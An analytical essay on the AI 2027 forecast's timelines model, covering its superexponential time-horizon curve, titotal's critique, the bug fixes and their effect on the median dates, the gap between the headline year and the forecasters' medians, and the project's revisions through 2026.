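Lifland and Jurkovic described in words a superexponential case in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In June 2025, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal turned that description into an equation in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

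Let H₀ be the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each later doubling time shrinks. The doublings take T₀, then T₀(1 − α), then T₀(1 − α)², and so on. The first *n* of them add up to

t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

Solving for *n* gives the number of doublings completed by time *t*:

n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α)

After *n* doublings the horizon is H₀ × 2ⁿ, so

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

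With the model's central values, this becomes 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^−6.58, where *t* is in months. As *t* approaches 45, the bracket shrinks to zero, and the negative exponent makes the horizon grow without limit. The horizon becomes infinite after T₀/α = 45 months, in January 2029, because the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into that time. The starting horizon, H₀, does not appear in T₀/α, so it does not affect this date.

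The next table shows how much α matters. Its figures are in months from the start and exclude any speedup from AI doing AI research, as well as the smaller adjustments for cost and internal lead.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a 10-year horizon | Difference | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 45 | 73 | 28 | Never |
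| 5% | 36 | 51 | 15 | 90 |
| 10% (the model's value) | 29 | 37 | 8 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 4 | 30 |
| 20% | 20 | 22 | 2 | 22.5 |

Moving from Jurkovic's threshold to Lifland's delays the forecast date by 28 months on the exponential curve but only 8 on the superexponential one. Lifland's own range for the threshold, from one month to 1,200 years, moves the date by more than five years on the first curve and 13 months on the second. The forecasters could therefore disagree enormously about how capable a superhuman coder must be and still arrive at similar dates. Their agreement comes from the curve they both assumed, so it isn't independent evidence for the date.

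All the figures in the table also scale with T₀. If the first doubling took seven months, as in METR's long-run trend, the horizon would become infinite after 70 months instead of 45.

To show how strange the curve is, titotal pointed out that it would predict a superhuman coder before the end of 2029 even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a threshold of a trillion years. A Reddit user had tried something similar on the full simulation, changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. On the superexponential curve alone, that change delays reaching a 1.5-month horizon by 15 months, compared with more than 13 years on the exponential curve.

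*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published by AI Futures Project in late 2025, answers that the starting horizon should not be changed alone. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much less capable AI must also have a much longer doubling time. The whole curve should shift to the right, so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes. The first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would then take about 16 years, and the horizon would become infinite after about 163 years.

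This answers the nanosecond example well. But AI did have a horizon of about 15 minutes in early 2025, and from that starting point the date when the horizon becomes infinite still depends only on T₀ and α.

### A guess entered without a range

Lifland and Jurkovic gave T₀ a range but used a single value for α, which titotal considered one of the model's worst faults. Doubling α from 10% to 20% moves Lifland's threshold 15 months earlier. In episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland recalled setting α crudely because the value seemed roughly reasonable.

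He had already added a range for α in May 2025, a month before the critique appeared, and this moved the median by only one month. The small effect is plausible because a range around 10% moves the date earlier in some runs and later in others, and many runs do not use α. Without a range, the model's dates had too narrow a spread, but the median depended much more on the choice of 10% as the central value.

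The critique also objected to the exact 15-minute starting horizon, because METR's estimates have wide error bars. The AI Futures Project replied that a range would make little difference, and the arithmetic supports this. Halving the starting horizon adds one doubling, which takes 4.5 months on the exponential curve and less than two months on the superexponential one.

### The speedup that bent both curves

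The model also allows for AI speeding up AI research. It measures progress in "2024-months", each equal to a month of progress at the 2024 rate. In Lifland's version, AI tools make algorithms improve about 1.1 times as fast at the start of the simulation, and this multiplier rises as progress accumulates, reaching 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. The multiplier applies to only half of all progress, because the other half comes from more computing power, which the model does not speed up.

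With Lifland's central inputs, the exponential curve puts a superhuman coder about 77 months away at the 2024 pace of progress, including the four months for speed and cost. The speedup shortens this to about 40 calendar months. On the superexponential curve, it shortens 41 months to about 21.

The "exponential" runs are therefore superexponential in calendar time, as titotal complained. The AI Futures Project replied that they are exponential in effective compute, and added a note to the forecast explaining that the label applies before the effects of automated research are included. Modeling the feedback is reasonable, but readers who saw 45% or 50% beside "exponential" could easily have thought that the forecasters gave this much weight to METR's trend simply continuing, which they did not.

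To test the speedup, titotal ran a backcast, which implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. For earlier years, the multiplier fell below 1, which would mean that AI tools had once slowed researchers down.

The AI Futures Project traced this to a bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code set the multiplier to the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which would have given 1 plus the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5, or 1.87. In the example above, the correction lengthens the exponential forecast from about 40 calendar months to about 50. In the full simulation, it moved the median by nine months.

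Lifland had corrected a larger mistake in May 2025, after suggestions from another outside critic, Peter Johnson. The original model assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, algorithms would improve twice as fast. But researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so by the time AI is that useful, each further improvement takes more work. The correction moved the median 13 months later.

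### The case for superexponential growth

These corrections left the curve in place. The April 2025 forecast gave two main reasons for it. METR's recent doubling times were shorter than the long-run average, and for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. A footnote added that the delay between training a model and releasing it had shrunk. titotal showed that a shrinking delay makes recent progress look faster than it was, and the team withdrew the footnote's argument.

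The team now relies most on an argument that Kwa and colleagues made in METR's paper. Lifland and Jurkovic also mentioned it in a footnote, where they doubted that it applied. If an AI can succeed at least 80% of the time at every task human experts can do, no task is too long for it, and its 80% horizon is infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if anyone builds such an AI, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

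An infinite horizon made no sense to titotal, because people could achieve an enormous amount in an extremely long time. AI Futures Project answered that the measure only compares AI with people, so an AI with an infinite horizon can do whatever people can do, however long it takes them, but not necessarily solve every problem. The team also requires the AI to work at least as quickly as a person and gives it more computing power for longer tasks, which makes an infinite horizon easier to reach.

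The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when or how sharply the curve bends. Growth could stay almost exponential until shortly before AI matches people at everything. The team accepts that this is conceivable but thinks a gradual bend is more likely.

To explain why the bend might start earlier, the team divides ability into specialised knowledge and skill at managing long projects, such as planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. An AI that moves from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly has to learn many separate facts and techniques, while one that moves from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly has to get better at managing projects. That skill helps with every part of every project, so each doubling should require less new ability as tasks get longer.

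Against this, titotal argued that AI systems learn from examples, and there are far more tutorials and worked solutions for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur can finish a one-week job by following tutorials and copying code, but a one-year project needs someone with years of experience. Nguyen and Fithian found no sign yet that longer doublings are easier. Outside the easy stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds roughly the same difficulty. But METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and Lifland expects the effect to become substantial only for tasks that take weeks or months, so these results do not settle the matter.

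Lifland later tested the 10% figure against his intuition. Without checking what his answers implied for α, he estimated how much harder it is to go from one hour to four hours than from one week to four weeks, and then compared weeks with years. The first comparison implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last, and the second implied about 30%. By these estimates, a constant 10% bends the curve too much at short horizons and too little at long ones. He found no better function that was equally simple, so he kept the same one for the team's next model, with a central value of 8%. Changing 10% to 8% moves the point at which the curve reaches infinity from 45 months to 56.

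### Six curves through the same points

Fixing the bug makes the superexponential curve fit the past much better and the exponential curve fit it worse. The equation shows why, even with the research speedup left out. METR put the 80% horizon of GPT-3, released in 2020, at about two seconds. Running the superexponential curve back to mid-2020 gives about four seconds, while an exponential with a 4.5-month doubling time gives about a seventh of a second. That exponential fits poorly because it projects a recent, faster rate into the past, so its poor fit is not evidence against exponential growth in general.

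The team admitted that the good fit was largely luck, because nobody had run this check before publication. It also considers METR's data weak evidence for superexponential growth, because the data points are few and come from three dissimilar sets of tasks.

The critique shows how little the data can decide. Its author fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to METR's results, and they matched the past almost equally well. One was the model's superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the last, and it gave an infinite time horizon by 2030. The other, in which the growth rate rises steadily, gave a horizon of a few months by then.

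To show how much such choices can change a forecast, titotal drew six possible futures without endorsing any. Some fit the data only if one accepts a reason for ignoring certain points, such as the claim that the earliest models are too weak to measure.

| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
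| AI 2027's superexponential curve with the research speedup | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential growth at the 2024–25 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth rate rises steadily | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential growth at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | Never | Never |

The dates run from about a year after the critique to never. Kwa and colleagues had avoided this problem by using an exponential, which has only two parameters and already fitted very well. With only 12 leading models to fit, they expected more complicated curves to fit noise in the data. They did not claim that the exponential would continue, and they listed reasons why growth might speed up or slow down but left those out of their calculation.

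The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique and said that it would have suited the team's own blog. The team defends the superexponential curve with the arguments about infinite horizons and project skills, not with the fit to the data. The simulation can work out the consequences of those arguments but cannot show that they are right. The 40% to 45% weight on superexponential growth and the 10% are both judgements about those arguments.

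### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the forecast's second method, which depends less on the curve. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that METR built. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best human's score after eight hours of work. They had fitted a curve to past scores, but they used their own dates instead of its output. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 rate would close each gap.

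| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling large, complex code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Managing several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learning a company's specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything not on the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

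The last column combines the views of two professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch accepted the same list of steps but explained why it expected them to take longer. Its median date was 2032, while Lifland's was December 2028 and Jurkovic's fell in 2027. The method's result depends mainly on how large people think the gaps are. For testing without ready-made feedback, FutureSearch's estimate is six times Jurkovic's.

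The shape of the curve matters less here because the horizon has to double only five times, from a central value of about 2.7 hours when AI masters RE-Bench to about 90 hours. With the model's three-month doubling time at that stage, this takes 15 months on the exponential curve and 12 on the superexponential one.

That three-month figure is questionable. The forecasters had lowered it from 4.5 months partly because superexponential growth would have shortened the doublings by then, but they also used it in the exponential runs, where doubling times should not change. The team conceded to titotal that this was not ideal but said it had little effect on the result.

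The model's gap estimates are harder to check than a time horizon because they concern systems that nobody had built. *Comments on AI 2027*, a LessWrong post, objects that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they keep finding new gaps after AI closes the old ones. According to a reply printed with the objection, this is a real danger, but earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from what superhuman coding needs. The model includes a gap for surprises, but its size is a guess about things the forecasters had not thought of.

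### What the corrections did to the date

The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for finding mistakes. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median for the trend-extension method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

Corrections to the AI 2027 timelines model pushed its median forecast back by 27 months. Johnson's suggestions and the other May 2025 changes account for 18 of those months, and fixing the interpolation bug accounts for the other nine. Most of the delay came from correcting mistakes about how much AI would speed up its own development. The median was 28 months away when the model came out in April 2025, so the corrections nearly doubled the wait.

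The team described revisions of this size as normal in a young field and pointed out that 30% is still a substantial chance of something so consequential. That is a fair reason to take 2027 seriously, but a weaker defence of the original calculation, which put the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 above 50%, partly because of an error that a simple backcast would have exposed.

The corrected model also still depended most on a judgement about the shape of the curve. On AXRP in 2026, Lifland gave superexponential growth a 90% probability, twice his original figure, with a wide range for how strongly the curve bends. He said the bend was very hard to set, and that such forecasts would depend on people's intuitions until forecasters could agree on which trend to extend and how.

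## What AI 2027 showed readers and what its model computed

The AI Futures Project points out that *AI 2027* went viral but its timelines model did not. Visitors to the website found a month-by-month story, starting in mid-2025, about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company has a superhuman coder by March 2027 and an AI far better than people at everything by the end of that year. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030 and one in which a short slowdown is enough to make them safe.

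*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) backed its story with five research supplements, on computing power, timelines, the speed of progress after coding is automated, the goals AIs might have, and security. It also named its authors and listed their records. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a forecast in 2021 that held up well, and Eli Lifland ranked first on a forecasting leaderboard run by RAND. The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, collected comments from over 100 people, and printed a recommendation from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

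Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the site, according to team figures quoted by titotal, and 166,000 had watched an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. In May 2025, The New York Times ran Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), a conversation with Kokotajlo, under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

### Where the year came from

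Kokotajlo had settled on 2027 long before the timelines model existed. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists his past predictions. From late 2022, his median date was 2027 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly an AI that outperforms top human experts at every cognitive task. The team began drafting the story in early 2024, more than a year before METR published its time horizons.

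On AXRP, Lifland recalled the reasoning behind that date. AI systems already seemed very good at most things except long tasks with many steps. Companies had done little training on such tasks, so a few more orders of magnitude of that training might be enough. Kokotajlo also couldn't find a benchmark on which scores would take until after 2027 to reach the maximum if the trend continued.

The model changed the forecasters' estimates but not the story's 2027 date. Early versions gave earlier dates than Lifland expected and helped move his AGI median from 2035 to 2032. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028, mainly because he found the benchmarks-and-gaps method persuasive. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and that the date "would be annoying to change". Lifland said much the same on AXRP.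 The team copied the supplement's figures for computing power into the story, but moving the plot by a year or two would have taken a lot of work, so the timelines supplement served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning.

The counterfactual test therefore has different results for the forecast and the headline claim. When the model's output changed, the authors changed their forecast but kept the year in the title. The shift was only one year, though, so it doesn't show what they would have done if the model had predicted 2040.

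### One distribution, several dates

Lifland and Jurkovic opened their supplement with a table of median forecasts for the superhuman coder and, in brackets, the range that holds 80% of the probability.

| Forecast, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time-horizon trend | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
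| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

As in the battery example, these distributions peak early and have a long tail of late dates, so the median falls later than the mode. Lifland's bottom row is close to a lognormal distribution that starts in April 2025, has its median in mid-2030 and puts a tenth of its probability before mid-2026. The most likely years in this lognormal are 2026 and 2027, at about 12% each, compared with 7% for 2030. About 19% of its probability falls before March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives in the story.

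The story's date can therefore be close to the most likely one and still be earlier than about four outcomes in five. Alexander used both descriptions at the launch, calling 2027 the modal prediction and the story an "80th percentile fast scenario". *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), noted the same pattern on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, where predictions for AGI peaked around 2027 but had a median of 2031. In the lognormal example, the event has only a 12% chance of happening in the most likely year, but most people probably take "the most likely year" to mean a year in which it will probably happen.

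The authors disclosed this from the start, though not prominently. Alexander subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In the first footnote on the site's front page, which Kokotajlo quotes in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the authors wrote that their medians were somewhat later and that the scenario showed "something like our mode". On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the team added a note to the front page itself saying that 2027 had been its modal year and its medians were later.

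The forecasters produced the bottom row of the table by adjusting the two models' results for whatever they thought the models had left out, such as geopolitics and the state of the economy. Lifland chose a later date because the models might be flawed or incomplete, and because other approaches to the question mostly suggested later dates. The general reason FutureSearch gave for such adjustments in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* is that people working inside a framework find it hard to consider every factor.

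This is sensible practice, but the adjustment moved Lifland's median almost three years later than his trend-extension result, and the supplement did not show how he chose the adjustment. For that reason, titotal declined to assess the adjusted forecast. So the dates readers could trace through the code were not the ones the forecasters believed.

### The curve beside the story

The graph most closely tied to the title appeared in an expandable box called "Why we forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027". It showed METR's measurements and a curve that bent upward through them, reaching a horizon of several years by March 2027. Readers who knew the project had a timelines model could easily have assumed that the curve came from it.

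The model did not generate the curve, and titotal found no trace of it in the published code. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. Using 15% instead brings Lifland's ten-year threshold nine months closer when the research speedup is left out. The graph also omitted the two earliest systems, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the fit look better, and it placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the model.

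The AI Futures Project replied that the curve was a simplified picture of progress in the story. It was meant to make each doubling of the time horizon 15% easier than the last, rather than 10%, as a crude allowance for AI speeding up research. Lifland had planned to replace it with a real run of the model but ran out of time before the launch. Well after the critique appeared, the team also found a bug in the code, which made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. The published curve therefore climbed too fast in 2025, before reaching about the right place at the start of 2027. It lies at the edge of the range even among simulation runs that produce a superhuman coder in March 2027. The team apologised for the bug and published a revised graph that includes real runs.

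The mistake mattered more once the authors used the curve to judge new AI systems. Soon after the launch, Alexander wrote that OpenAI's newest models had landed on "the faster curve we predicted". Kokotajlo was more careful, saying it was far too early to call but the data seemed consistent with AI 2027's "controversial superexponential prediction". titotal objected that a match with this curve did not show whether the model was good.

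The AI Futures Project answered that it had, if anything, understated its case. The model's central run was lower than the published curve in 2025, so the new results would have looked like even stronger evidence for an early date if compared with that run. The project was right about the direction of this effect. But it also conceded that the results were mostly evidence of how quickly horizons were doubling, not of whether the doublings were getting shorter, since exponential growth at the faster recent rate would have fitted them too.

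GPT-5 shows how little a single result can settle. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes, compared with 15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Counting from Claude's release in February, the horizon was doubling about every seven months, which is METR's long-run rate. Counting from 1 April, when the simulation begins, it was doubling about every five months, close to the model's 4.5. (The AI Futures Project puts the second figure at four months, but only by counting 3.2 months between 1 April and 7 August instead of 4.2.)

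### The fit that never reached the simulation

The benchmarks-and-gaps method begins with a chart of past AI scores on METR's RE-Bench problems. The best AI had scored about 0.6, and the forecasters estimated that the best human would score 1.5. They fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling, to the past scores. The curve reaches 1.5 sometime in 2026.

Scores that are still climbing give very little information about their ceiling, so the forecasters assumed one of about 2.0. They reported that raising or lowering it by 0.25 moved the predicted date by only half a year. titotal pointed out that they had tried only ceilings above 1.5, and that with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the score the forecast required. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, the fit implied that AI had almost reached it already, which titotal did not believe either.

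These objections don't affect the forecast, because the forecasters entered their own dates rather than using the dates from the fit. Lifland was 80% confident that AI would reach a score of 1.5 between September 2025 and January 2031. Jurkovic was equally confident that it would do so between August 2025 and November 2026.

titotal originally called this the "most clear-cut falsehood" in the write-up, in the belief that it had left these dates out of its account of the method. In fact they were in a table in the RE-Bench section. titotal withdrew the word "falsehood" and apologised, but still argued that the write-up implied that the curve's output went into the model.

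Readers can check this in *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027*, the Alignment Forum copy of the supplement, which lacks the later edits. The hand-entered ranges come soon after the fit and differ between forecasters, so one fitted curve could not have produced both, as the AI Futures Project says. Below the ranges, the supplement notes that nobody had set a new record on RE-Bench in the first quarter of 2025, so the fit was probably a little too fast. This reason for departing from the curve could justify a later date, such as Lifland's median, but it can't explain Jurkovic's range, which is centred earlier than the fit. A careful reader could tell that the dates were judgements, but not what all of them were based on.

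The team has since added a sentence saying that the forecasts were "informed by but not only derived from" the fit. The team also basically agreed with titotal that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, blamed this largely on time pressure, and left the step out of its next model. The chart is a small but clear case of rhetorical scaffolding, because it made the first stage of the forecast look like an extrapolation from data when each forecaster had decided how much weight to give the data.

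### Warnings and appearances

titotal's wider complaint was that a casual reader would see all the graphs and assume that the forecast rested on solid extrapolation. The AI Futures Project replied that it had never claimed this. The front page called the scenario a "best guess", said that trend extrapolations had "informed" it, and described the authors' task as impossible, like predicting how a world war in 2027 would go.

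The timelines supplement had no warning as explicit as these. The team added one in December 2025, saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The team also argued that people familiar with such forecasts know they involve guesswork, but accepted that it might have explained this better to everyone else. With an audience approaching a million, most readers were probably unfamiliar with such forecasts. Readers also can't learn from a general warning about uncertainty that a particular curve came from a separate calculation, or that the simulation didn't use a particular fit.

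### The argument over the title

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had already dismissed the scenario as fiction, responded with *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. Marcus wrote that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". He added that Vice President Vance had mentioned the scenario, that many of its talking points had resonated in Washington, and that national policy now rested on an idea with no sound analysis behind it.

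*AI 2027* had not predicted that AGI would probably arrive in 2027, so there was no such prediction to postpone. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two years, from 2028 to 2030. Krishnan's anger, as Marcus describes it, makes sense for somebody who took the title as a prediction. Marcus made the opposite mistake by declaring that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term "and never was". A median of around 2030 leaves a substantial chance of an earlier date, and nobody could have ruled one out in 2025. The team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by mid-2026 AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

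The confusion returned when the team released a new model at the end of December 2025. The Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the "possible destruction of humanity", and Inc. wrote that he had predicted it for 2027. In their January 2026 clarification, Lifland and colleagues said that they had never been confident of 2027. They also said that journalists had mistakenly compared the old mode with a new median, and had mistakenly attributed to Kokotajlo the default results on the new model's website, which used Lifland's parameters.

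Together these errors can make a revision look much larger than it was. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half, from 2031 to the start of 2035. A reader who compares the 2027 in the title with Lifland's new median gets a delay of about eight years, a revision neither forecaster made. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* did make the distinction, saying that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. Lifland and colleagues accepted that the comparison was tricky, since they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently.

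A month-by-month story has to happen in some year, and any year the authors picked would probably have been wrong. They also stated the uncertainty plainly in their supplement, where the first table included ranges running past 2050. These are good reasons for setting the story in 2027, but weaker ones for putting the year in the title, which the format did not require. They also don't justify the box in which the authors promised to explain why they "forecast" a superhuman coder in early 2027. On AXRP, Lifland said that the name had helped fix people's attention on the date more than the team had anticipated. He still thought that many readers had rightly moved towards believing that powerful AI could arrive soon. The simulations supported that more modest claim, since all of them gave a substantial chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

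## Whether the forecast follows the model when evidence arrives

The AI Futures Project kept 2027 in the title of its forecast after its forecasters had moved to later dates. Since then it has revised its forecasts four times and published reasons for each revision. This makes the counterfactual test easier to apply, because readers can see what the forecasters concluded when the results changed rather than guess what they would have concluded.

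Forecasters can revise a date because new data change a parameter, because they restructure the model, or because they change their minds about something nobody has measured. The table separates these causes. Its first three rows cover the full automation of coding, and the last covers the automation of AI research as a whole.

| Revision | Change in date | Data | Structure | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
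| December 2025 | 3 to 5 years later than in the old model | – | A new model | AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo: late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland: early 2032 to mid-2030 | METR's enlarged task collection, three new AI systems | – | Shorter doubling times, and a lower threshold for Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: to November 2027. Lifland: to January 2030 | Staff surveys, company revenue | Two more ways to set the threshold, time for retraining | Weights on the three methods and many of their inputs |
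| November 2026 | All: likely in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic | Nothing settled | Acceptance of METR's estimate |

### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters choose the time horizon they think such an AI needs, and the model converts it into an amount of effective compute. The model then simulates how soon a leading company gets there as its computing power and staff grow and AI does more of the research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the forecast for full coding automation was about three to five years later than before, in significant part because the team now expected smaller speedups from AI along the way. Corrections to the original model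 had already moved its forecast later.

The new model has the same main weakness as the old one. METR (2026) pointed out in January that the dates it predicts depend heavily on exactly how superexponential the growth in time horizons will be, and that there is little data on this.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's first year with events and found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but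 Lifland and Kokotajlo considered these a worse guide. By July, more data had raised their estimate to about 75%.

This let the team forecast without the model. In the scenario, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence fills 2027. At 65% of that speed, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

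The April revision brought Kokotajlo's date forward by more than a year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

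A plain exponential shows roughly how much each change mattered. METR put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, which suggests an 80% horizon of perhaps two and a half hours. Getting from there to three years of working time takes about 11 doublings. Cutting each doubling from 5.5 months to 4 shortens the forecast by 17 months, and lowering the threshold to one year shortens it by another 6. The data therefore account for most of the change, but they were noisy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 12-hour estimate a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is so wide because the newest AI systems could already do nearly all of METR's tasks. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months at Kokotajlo's new four-month doubling time.

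### Three methods that agreed

By August the team wanted to rely less on time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two alternatives. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the team prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

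A simplified version of the uplift method has three parameters: the present uplift *u*, the uplift *U* at which an Automated Coder arrives, and the time *T* in which *u* − 1 doubles. The wait is

T × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's central values were a present uplift of 2, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of five months. They give a wait of 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028. The wait depends heavily on the present uplift. It would be 44 months with an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, and 13 months with the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff had reported in April.

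Both of those figures have known faults. The 1.04 comes from an experiment whose result METR (2026) considered unreliable and probably too low, because many developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. Staff surveys probably give figures that are too high. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. The team argued that a constant bias in the surveys would not distort the trend. That is right if staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, but the starting value would still be too high.

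Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods "gave basically the same answer, independently", and became somewhat more confident. The methods use different data, but each one only sets how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The same simulation then calculates when a company will have that much, so an error in the simulation would move all three dates together.

The same person also chose the inputs to each method. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Lifland had also seen the output of the simplified uplift model before setting his own uplift values. For the revenue method, the team had to guess how much a company would earn when it had an Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the team entered five- to sevenfold because it expected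 growth to slow.

The underlying trends may also share a cause. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability, including METR's time horizon, had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If that boost is temporary, it could have inflated recent growth in time horizons, uplift and revenue.

Kokotajlo's final median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, although both used the same three methods. Lifland had moved his date later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. The agreement among the methods therefore shows that Kokotajlo's assumptions were consistent with one another. That is some evidence, but much weaker than agreement among three separate teams would have been.

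### What METR found at Anthropic

Less than three months later, METR published a result that was very unlikely under the model. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

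Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Progress was measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it.

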